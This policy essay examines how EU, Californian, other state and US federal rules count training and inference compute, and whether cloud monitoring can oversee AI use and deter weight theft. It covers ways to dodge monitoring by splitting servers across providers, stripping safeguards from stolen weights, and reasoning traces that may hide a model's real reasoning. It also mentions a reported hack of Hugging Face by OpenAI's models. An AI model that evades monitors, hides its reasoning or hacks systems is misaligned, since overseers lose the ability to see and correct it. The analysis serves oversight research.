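Lawmakers kept training compute as the main trigger for regulation and added to it. The European Union began counting some of the inference done inside a lab, and California combined a compute threshold with a test of company revenue. Neither counts the compute a model uses to answer the public. In Washington, nothing replaced the reporting threshold that Trump revoked in January 2025, and officials and members of Congress moved toward judging models by how dangerous they are.

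*Beyond Training* lists the European threshold as silent on inference. That is true of inference at deployment but not of inference during training.

### What the European Union counts

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks earlier, explain how officials will apply the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

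As a general rule, a provider must count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If it trains the model on synthetic data that isn't public, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts.

The general rule seems to cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning too, since they contribute to its capabilities. If a developer discards nine out of ten attempts and trains once on the rest, including the compute used to generate all the attempts makes the total for this stage more than four times as large.

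Providers don't have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, research that only teaches the staff something, or training reward models. They also don't have to count compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

The most important exemption lets a provider that distills a model leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them, which takes another 4.2 × 10^23. The small model's counted total is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold.

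The company might not avoid the rules this way, because the guidelines define a model broadly. Under them, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it could argue that the small model is a later stage of the large one.

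The broad definition matters more for reasoning models than for distilled ones. A company might pre-train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, release it, and use the same amount again on reinforcement learning a year later. The two runs add up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold after its release. The provider has to estimate the model's total compute to within 30% before pre-training starts, and then keep track of it for as long as it develops the model, in case it has to notify the Commission.

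Read literally, the rule on synthetic data covers some inference at deployment. If a company trains its model on answers the model gave to users, the compute that produced those answers would count, because they are private text written by a model. The Commission was probably thinking of data that companies generate specifically for training.

### When another company adds the reasoning

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model released by someone else becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

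If a company can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses one-third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The lower figure is based on 10^23 FLOP because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than that to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

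Reasoning training could easily stay under the one-third threshold. DeepSeek-R1's took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Even the highest estimate for o1's, 30% of its base model's compute, is just under the threshold. An outside company that had produced the same improvement from someone else's model would probably have had no duties as a provider.

The Commission chose one-third because it expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly. It did not show that smaller modifications have little effect, and o1 is strong evidence that they can change a model significantly too. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test and describe it as mainly forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But one-third is only an indicator, so officials could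 still argue that a smaller run of reasoning training had changed a model enough to make the modifier a provider.

DeepSeek developed both R1 and its base model, so the one-third rule would not apply. Under the guidelines, the two would count as one model totalling about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is too little for the systemic-risk presumption but well above 10^23, so DeepSeek would have had the lighter duties of an ordinary general-purpose provider. An open-source licence can exempt a provider from some of these duties, such as technical documentation. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but a regulator would learn little from either about whether the model could help with hacking or weapons.

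### Capability in European law

The AI Act formally treats training compute only as evidence of a model's capabilities. A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission interprets this as a moving standard, which rises as the most advanced models improve.

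A provider above the threshold can therefore argue that its model has fallen behind the most advanced ones. The Commission will look at benchmark scores and at how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. This would help the owner of an old and mediocre model like Inflection-2. A provider can't use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address.

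The Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

This power comes closest to solving the problem that inference scaling created, because a designation can rest on what a model does with a large reasoning budget, but someone has to notice the model first. The Act provides for further legislation to specify benchmarks and other tests of capability. Until that exists, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or is a large enough modification of a model already in the class. A company has no duty to report a 10^24 FLOP model, even if it rivals the best in the world.

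The Commission did not hurry to fill this gap. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items postponed.

As Ord noted, inference compute does appear in the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can follow to show that they comply. Companies that follow it are supposed to draw out a model's full abilities when they evaluate it for dangerous capabilities, for example by adjusting how long it reasons and which tools it has. A company may prove its compliance in another adequate way, but following the Code is simpler.

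The Code's safety rules apply to models already in the systemic-risk class. A large inference budget can change the result of a test, and therefore which safeguards a model needs, but it can't bring a smaller model into the class.

### Pressure to raise the European threshold

By 2026 the main complaint about the 10^25 FLOP threshold was that it would soon cover too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

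This complaint, that dozens of unremarkable models are crossing 10^25 FLOP, is a reason to raise the threshold, whereas the worry that inference lets a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a much larger one is a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude o1 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and probably o3 and GPT-5. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate models to cover many of the best in the world.

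The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, when *Beyond Training* appeared. The EU had amended the AI Act that summer, and the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes, including delays of 12 to 16 months to the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of certain products built on these models. That could help the office oversee inference compute, because the maker of a product often decides how long the model reasons and how many attempts it makes.

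The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### California's compute and revenue tests

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He presented it as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation (Governor of California, 2025). The law kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced its test of training cost with one of company revenue.

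The California Department of Technology has published the definitions, each of which builds on the one before. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little income.

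SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Pistillo and Villalobos had wanted American rules to ignore fine-tuning that used less than 15% of the original compute, but SB 53 has no such minimum. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning would be covered, though it would fall below the threshold if only pre-training counted.

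The European and Californian counts compare as follows:

| Compute used for | EU (10^25) | California (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counts | counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, including discarded data | not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | does not count | not mentioned |
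| Modifying another company's model | brings duties above one-third of the original's training compute | brings duties only if the modifier itself uses more than 10^26 |
| Answering users | generally does not count | does not count |

California is much more lenient toward companies that modify other people's models. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Repeating R1's reasoning training on someone else's open-weight model would take less than a hundredth of that.

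Like the Executive Order, SB 53 would have excluded o1, and it excludes most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, as it probably did with Mythos Preview. But that status does not make a company's smaller models frontier models, and the summaries of catastrophic risk that developers send to the state are about frontier models.

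The revenue test moves the law part of the way toward regulating companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's safety protocols became "frontier AI frameworks", which only large frontier developers have to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed a test based on research spending instead. A spending test of $1 billion would cover a young lab that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing. Under a revenue test of $500 million, the same lab would not need a framework, however capable its models were.

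### A review that favours simple numbers

The legislature knew that the definitions might become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it applied to, but amendments removed both provisions. The department can only make recommendations, so any change to the threshold needs a new law, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold by a delegated act.

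The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Inference compute meets all three criteria poorly, and revenue meets them much better. A developer doesn't know in advance how long its customers will run a model, and outsiders can't see how many attempts those customers make.

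Training compute is a less useful criterion than it once was because outsiders can't estimate it from a reasoning model's benchmark scores. The department might reasonably prefer to rely more on company size.

The law came under more pressure in the summer of 2026. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considered it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In November, Newsom proposed a much stronger regime, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under his proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous system in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

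The proposals also call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Testing after release would help most in keeping up with inference scaling. The testers could come through two laws that California has already passed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

If the baseline standards really applied to every AI company, the state would not need a compute threshold, but it would have to decide how much testing to require of thousands of companies whose models pose little danger.

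### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Unlike California's SB 53, it also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

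Illinois has since enacted its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws mostly require a company to explain what it is doing, so if they fail to cover a model, the public loses information rather than a safeguard the state would have imposed.

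### Federal action without a public threshold

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to the top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treated these events together as a licensing system in practice.

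For nearly three weeks, the government kept two specific models off the market. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, and the European Commission could not restrict access to a model until August. A government that chooses models individually doesn't need to decide how many FLOP to count for a reasoning model. It can act against a small model that runs for a long time as easily as against a large one.

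The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot predict or check the decision. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating frontier models but would not publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

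Secrecy is a particular problem when a model's performance depends on its inference budget, because a test result is hard to interpret if you don't know how many attempts the testers allowed. The good reasons for keeping some test questions secret don't apply to the size of the budget. A developer can also calculate before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it will pass an unpublished test.

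Congress had three major proposals before it by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that the November version added a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves.
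- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

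Under all three, the decision to block a model would depend on how dangerous it is. A training-compute threshold could still help decide which models get tested, as Heim and Koessler had proposed in 2024. The regulator would also have to choose an inference budget for the tests. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be best placed to choose it well, because they could see how long the company itself lets a model run on difficult work. However, most of that draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and testing practices could change a great deal in that time.

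None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its 10^26 threshold whatever Congress decided. But if Congress defined frontier models differently, SB 53 would require the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with the federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allowed.

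## Does the compute needed to run models make AI easier to oversee?

The compute that models use to answer the public might help governments oversee AI, even though these laws don't count it. If a model needs a lot of hardware to perform well, it is hard to run at scale in secret. On this view, inference scaling makes AI easier to oversee even though it weakens thresholds based on training compute.

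### The argument for visibility

The argument has five steps:

1. Long reasoning makes each answer take more chip time.
2. Anyone who wants to use such a model at scale must therefore own or rent many chips.
3. Most of those chips belong to a few cloud companies and AI developers.
4. Cloud companies can identify their customers, and they already measure how much hardware each one uses.
5. A government can require them to keep those records, report unusual use and cut off customers who break the rules.

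Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in 2024, but its last three steps are older than o1. In March of that year, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed that cloud companies do for AI roughly what banks do against money laundering. They would protect models from theft, keep records, verify who their largest customers are and roughly what they are running, and deny chips to those who break the rules.

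The proposal covered inference as well as training. Inference compute, unlike training compute, indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, which matters if the model can do harm. Heim and his co-authors still considered training especially practical to monitor because it takes so much compute.

In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview from soon after OpenAI announced o3, Heim gave the first two steps of the argument. He said that a query that used to take one second might now take ten, and that the chips working on it are unavailable to other users. But he was discussing chip exports, and he did not conclude that AI would be easier for governments to oversee.

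In *Scaling inference* (January 2025), Ryan Kidd expected fewer actors to be able to run a future reasoning model at full output than to run an equally capable model that was simply larger. This made him less worried about the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that one reckless actor among many will do something the others would all avoid. Fewer capable actors are also easier to oversee, provided the overseers can identify them.

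### What a cloud provider can see

Billing records are the most reliable evidence of how much compute a customer used. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify this. The provider can use the chips' rated speed to estimate the most compute the customer could have used. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed, though the usual calculation from the same figures gives about 38,000. Very few customers rent that many.

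Providers can learn more from power use, traffic between servers and how busy the chips are. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside internet. A service with many users, by contrast, receives requests from outside all day. Six cloud companies told Heim and his co-authors that providers often collect such data already to improve their services.

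Software used measurements like these to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy in one set of more than 3,000 jobs. But real data centres are more varied, and some customers would try to disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A provider can't normally see which model a customer is running or what the answers are for, so a company screening drug candidates could look much the same as a gang writing malware. Finding out would mean inspecting the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to do except in narrow circumstances. Special hardware may eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as which safety test they ran, without revealing anything else.

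The proposal is also weaker where the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm or have close financial ties, because both then gain from rapid progress and have little reason to report each other. Heim and colleagues suggested protecting whistleblowers and sending in inspectors.

They left out services that sell access to a ready-made model. Someone who uses ChatGPT doesn't rent chips, and the cloud company sees their requests only as part of OpenAI's total usage. Only OpenAI can tell one user from another. The AI company can therefore see much of the inference that a regulator might care about, but the cloud company, which is the independent intermediary, cannot.

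### One server or hundreds

How easily overseers can detect someone from their hardware depends on what that person wants to do. For example, DeepSeek-Math-V2, an open-weight model from late 2025, has 685 billion parameters, takes up 689 gigabytes, and can reach gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad when it uses extra inference compute (Willison, 2025).

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of chip memory, so one copy of the model fits easily. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. The H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts and takes up part of one rack. If it generates 10,000 tokens a second when handling many requests together, it generates about 860 million a day.

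| Use | Tokens per day | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million users, ten 500-token answers each | 5 billion | 6 | 48 |
| The same users, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer | 205 billion | about 240 | about 1,900 |
| One project making 1,000 attempts at each of 40 problems, 20,000 tokens per attempt | 800 million | 1 | 8 |

The server counts in the table cover average demand, and a public service might need twice as many at busy times. The comparison supports the hopeful argument for large services, because reasoning means the same service needs about 40 times as many servers, and a company renting 240 servers is a significant customer. It doesn't support the argument for the project in the last row, which makes 40,000 long attempts a day on a single server.

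Even the large service uses little compute by the standards of training. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips of this kind. The service with a million users has about 2% of that. On the same assumptions, an operator could serve around 50 million people before reaching the threshold, and could stay below it indefinitely by spreading its chips across several sites. A government that wanted reporting to cover inference would need a much lower threshold, and would then receive reports from many more companies.

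Smaller models are even harder to oversee because people can run them without a cloud company. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said that people could run small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on "a handful of Mac minis", though these are weaker than the full model.

Any particular ability also becomes harder to spot over time. Ruiloba Portilla's more cautious estimate is that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling 27-fold a year. If hardware needs fell as fast, the service with 240 servers could offer the same quality a year later with nine. The most advanced services could stay conspicuous, though, because the owner might well keep all 240 servers and offer something better.

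### Why inference is harder to watch than training

Ord objected that inference doesn't have to happen in one place. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so developers usually put them close together. Copies of a model that answer separate requests don't need to communicate. Smaller companies and sites can therefore supply inference, and governments can't track new frontier models just by watching the largest data centres. Ord expected know-your-customer rules (checks on customers' identities) and data-centre monitoring to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

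Heim and his co-authors answered this for training by arguing that a threshold slightly above the largest existing model would cover the next generation, which typically needs ten times the compute. A developer trying to evade it would have to split the run among more than ten providers, each with a huge cluster, and would lose a lot of efficiency.

That answer doesn't work for inference. The operator of the 240-server service could rent ten servers from each of 24 companies and lose very little. The companies would notice only if they compared their customer records. Heim and colleagues proposed sharing information in ways that protect privacy, but they recognised that this could conflict with competition law and commercial secrecy.

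Ord's objection is weaker for the best closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic can use chips in many buildings, but a regulator still has only two companies to ask. Their customers can't run the models elsewhere unless somebody steals the weights. The objection matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can run wherever there are suitable chips.

Ball worried more that overseeing inference would require somebody to watch all use of language models. He argued in Hyperdimensional that this would invade people's privacy, push much of that use "into the shadows," and reward anyone who built AI infrastructure beyond the state's reach.

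The proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud* is much less intrusive than the one Ball attacked. It covers a small number of very large customers and relies mostly on how much hardware they use. Nearly all of these customers are companies, and European privacy law, for example, protects data about individuals much more strictly than data about firms. But a regulator who looks only at very large customers will never notice the project on one server. To find it, the regulator would have to examine thousands of small customers and look at what they are doing, and Ball's objection would then apply in full.

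Regulators have more need to know the purpose of inference than they did with training. Training runs of 10^26 FLOP are rare enough for a regulator to look into every one. Heavy inference is a normal part of business, so a regulator who sees it still has to find out what it is for. Caputo noted that reliance on pre-training had let regulation stay focused and fairly light. He suggested that governments monitor inference compute and called for them to build more regulatory capacity, which this monitoring would require.

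What overseers can learn depends largely on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who could notice | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Many rented chips | The cloud company | Who the customer is and how much compute it uses, but not the purpose |
| The developer's own chips | The developer, or an inspector | Potentially everything, if the developer cooperates |
| A commercial model that users reach online | The company selling access | The account, the number of tokens and usually the content |
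| One rented server | The cloud company | That it has another small customer |
| Privately owned hardware | Probably nobody | At most, that somebody bought the chips |

Visibility is therefore most useful against harms that grow with the number of copies running. If an AI agent generates 50 tokens a second, the server in the example can run about 200 agents at once, so a hacking campaign with 10,000 agents needs 50 servers. A cloud company has a fair chance of identifying a customer that size, although a modest startup might also rent 50 servers. It has little chance of spotting someone who needs only one dangerous answer. The company's records could still help investigators afterwards if they found a server or an account to trace.

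### Customer identification and its fate

The United States came closest to putting cloud companies in this role. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make them report foreign customers who trained very large models. In early 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Critics said the rule would do little to stop hackers, while harming privacy and making American companies less competitive.

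Heim and colleagues wanted the checks on large-scale AI to cover American customers as well as foreign ones, since a dangerous model could just as easily be built in the United States. The order's reporting duty for foreign customers applied only to training, so a customer abroad could have used any amount of inference compute without triggering a report.

The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to report foreign training runs. The identity checks were also based on a 2021 order about cyberattacks, which the revocation left in place.

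Companies built many of the necessary systems for their own purposes, such as billing and stopping abuse. *Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all identify the accounts that use their models and can trace requests to those accounts. An account is weaker evidence of who is using a model than the checks a bank makes on its customers, because the account holder may be acting for someone else.

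The records don't last long, either. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. An investigator who learned of misuse two months after it happened might find no log.

Google's cloud service is a working example of the intermediary that Heim and his co-authors had in mind. It keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. Google does this under its terms of service, without a law requiring it. The logs contain what people wrote, so they are much closer to the surveillance that worried Ball than a record of rented chips would be.

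### The 2026 survey of oversight tools

*Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to oversee inference. Six monitor activity, seven verify that reports are true, and seven enforce limits. The survey rates 15 of them as deployable now, including token counts, identified accounts, limits on the number of requests and the power to suspend a customer. "Deployable" means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could rely on it.

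The other five show where the technology is still missing:

- **Within two or three years:** proof that a request ran inside a protected part of a chip, and logs that use a model's internal activity to classify the kind of work it is doing.
- **After more research:** mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and hardware certificates attached to each answer.
- **Speculative:** measuring the energy that each request uses. Data centres measure their total power, but none of the four companies reports it by request.

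The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 tools, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

The survey then assesses how well the tools would work against people trying to get around them. It considers developers, companies that run models, users, and people who retrain models, each with low, medium or state-level resources. Thirteen tools are adequate against a user with low resources, six against a user with medium resources, and only three against a user with state-level resources.

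The results are worst for a state that runs models on its own servers. Of the 20 tools, 17 are inadequate and three are partly adequate: proof from protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the number of requests.

Proofs, signatures and request limits seem to do little to constrain a state that uses an open-weight model for its own purposes. The state has no reason to produce proofs or signatures for anyone else, and no commercial provider can limit its requests. The survey's argument for request limits is that anyone running such a model would still need a commercial platform to reach a large market, but this is irrelevant to a state that isn't selling anything.

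People who retrain a model can remove the safeguards built into its weights. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or account suspension, may still work if the provider runs the servers, but they stop working once the model is moved to private hardware.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, which gives the provider more to inspect. *Beyond Training* finds that inspecting this text is adequate for catching users with low or medium resources, because attempts to trick the model often show up in it. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and someone who controls the model can hide the text or train the model to write it differently.

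The three model developers also show customers different amounts of their models' reasoning. OpenAI, for instance, provides only summaries, so an outside auditor using a customer account would see less than OpenAI can.

Oversight of inference may nonetheless be the best option for countries without large training clusters. They can't inspect training runs abroad, but they can set conditions for companies that serve their residents. This gets complicated when a user in one country sends a request to a company in another, which processes it in a third.

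Networks that split a single request among many volunteers' computers make oversight harder still, although a regulator can at least identify the network. *Beyond Training* finds no shared means of monitoring models on private machines, so it falls back on governing the chips.

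## Did inference scaling make stolen or leaked weights less dangerous?

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it on private hardware, where the provider's accounts, logs and filters don't apply. But the thief still needs chips, and early in 2025 two writers argued that inference scaling had therefore made theft less worthwhile.

### The argument that theft is worth less

Before o1, the cost of running a model hardly affected the case for guarding its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, set out that case. The weights embody the whole cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To misuse a model, someone who had its weights needed only its architecture, which the weights might reveal, and the compute to run it, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At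 that price, GPT-4's training cost would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Ord asked in February 2025 what would happen if training compute stayed at GPT-4's level while inference compute per task grew a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save the thief the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, but better algorithms and cheaper chips were cutting that cost by about three-quarters each year. A $100 million saving would shrink to $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and running it at the scale of a leading commercial service would cost far more than training it had.

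Ryan Kidd had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier by considering who could afford to use a stolen model. At the time, o3's high setting cost an estimated $3,000 per puzzle. Kidd thought a terrorist group that stole such a model would struggle to find the money or hardware to make much use of it. A state that stole one might still lose out to a rival with more chips and electricity.

Ord's scenario has not held up well, because training compute kept growing. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, so stealing a frontier model's weights saves more money than it did in 2024. Ord also values the weights at the cost of training a replacement, which makes sense for a thief who could train one, such as a rival company with its own chips and researchers. A criminal gang could never train a frontier model, so its alternative to theft is a worse model or a commercial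 one with safeguards.

### How much a thief saves

If a model costs T to train and the thief then spends R on running it, theft saves this share of the total:

T / (T + R)

The table assumes that training costs $100 million. The last column shows the saving if the same work had needed only a hundredth as much inference compute, as it might have before inference scaling.

| Use of the stolen model | Running cost | Share saved by theft | Share saved at a hundredth of the running cost |
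|---|---|---|---|
| One hard problem | $3,000 | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| A sustained project | $1 million | 99% | 99.99% |
| A medium-sized service | $100 million | 50% | 99% |
| A large commercial service | $1 billion | 9% | 91% |

Ord's argument holds for the large service, where a hundredfold rise in running costs cuts the saving from 91% to 9%, though with Grok 4's training cost the saving would still be a third. The same rise makes practically no difference to someone with one hard problem. As the appendix to Ord's February essay explains, someone with a single question could have the model generate trillions of tokens, as many as it trained on, before the running cost became significant compared with the training cost.

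Ord softened the claim in October 2025, writing that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He also warned about thieves who need only a few answers, so a developer might even have to guard models that would seem too weak to worry about if they answered straight away.

### What one harmful task costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the cost of a demanding task of the kind that worries governments. Its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

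*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50.

The results are a better guide to what a thief could do than to what an ordinary customer could do, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train those safeguards away. A real target might be harder to attack, because AISI's network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

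A thief could make about 600,000 such runs at $168 each before spending the cost of a $100 million training run. A campaign of 10,000 runs would cost $1.7 million, so theft would still save 98% of the combined cost of training and running the model. Running costs therefore matter much more to someone setting up a rival to ChatGPT than to someone planning a very large number of break-ins.

A thief might pay more than $168, because OpenAI can spread the cost of each server over many customers. Suppose the stolen model fits on one server with eight chips, each renting for $3 an hour. A 15.4-hour run would cost about $370, or $3,700 if the model needed ten servers. Kidd's terrorist group could probably afford either amount.

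The group would have more trouble with a task on which most attempts fail. The average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works, so a task that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 at the same price per attempt. That might deter a small gang, at least until prices fell, but it would not deter a state.

The cost of running models whose weights anyone can download also suggests what a thief would pay to run stolen ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on an easier simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At RAND's 2024 price, 100 million tokens could have cost up to $500.

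The open-weight models were cheap to run but did not get through the network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, a larger budget would not necessarily have helped. This is some evidence against Ord's warning that inference scaling lets more models reach a dangerous level. It also suggests why someone might still want to steal a frontier model when weaker ones are free.

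### What thieves want the weights for

High running costs matter most to a thief who wants to sell access to the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, Banerjee doubts that anyone would steal weights for that purpose. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. So the kind of theft that inference scaling discourages most was already unattractive.

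Banerjee thought other motives were stronger, including removing a model's safeguards in order to misuse it. The thief might also sell the weights to another state or publish them for ideological reasons. Kidd expected fewer actors to be able to run an expensive reasoning model at full output, but a thief who can't afford to run one can give it to someone who can. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely.

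RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Early access to an unreleased model may be the most valuable thing a state could steal. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that is used only inside the company and speeds up AI research fivefold. A country that was behind could steal it to catch up. Running costs would limit this kind of theft, because research on that scale needs many copies working at once.

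Suppose the state has 10,000 chips and can run 200 agents on each eight-chip server, or 250,000 agents at once. If inference scaling makes each piece of research take 100 times as many tokens, those agents will do only as much work as 2,500 could before. Kidd's point about chips and electricity is strongest in this case. Yet even a few thousand capable AI researchers could be very useful to a country without a comparable model of its own.

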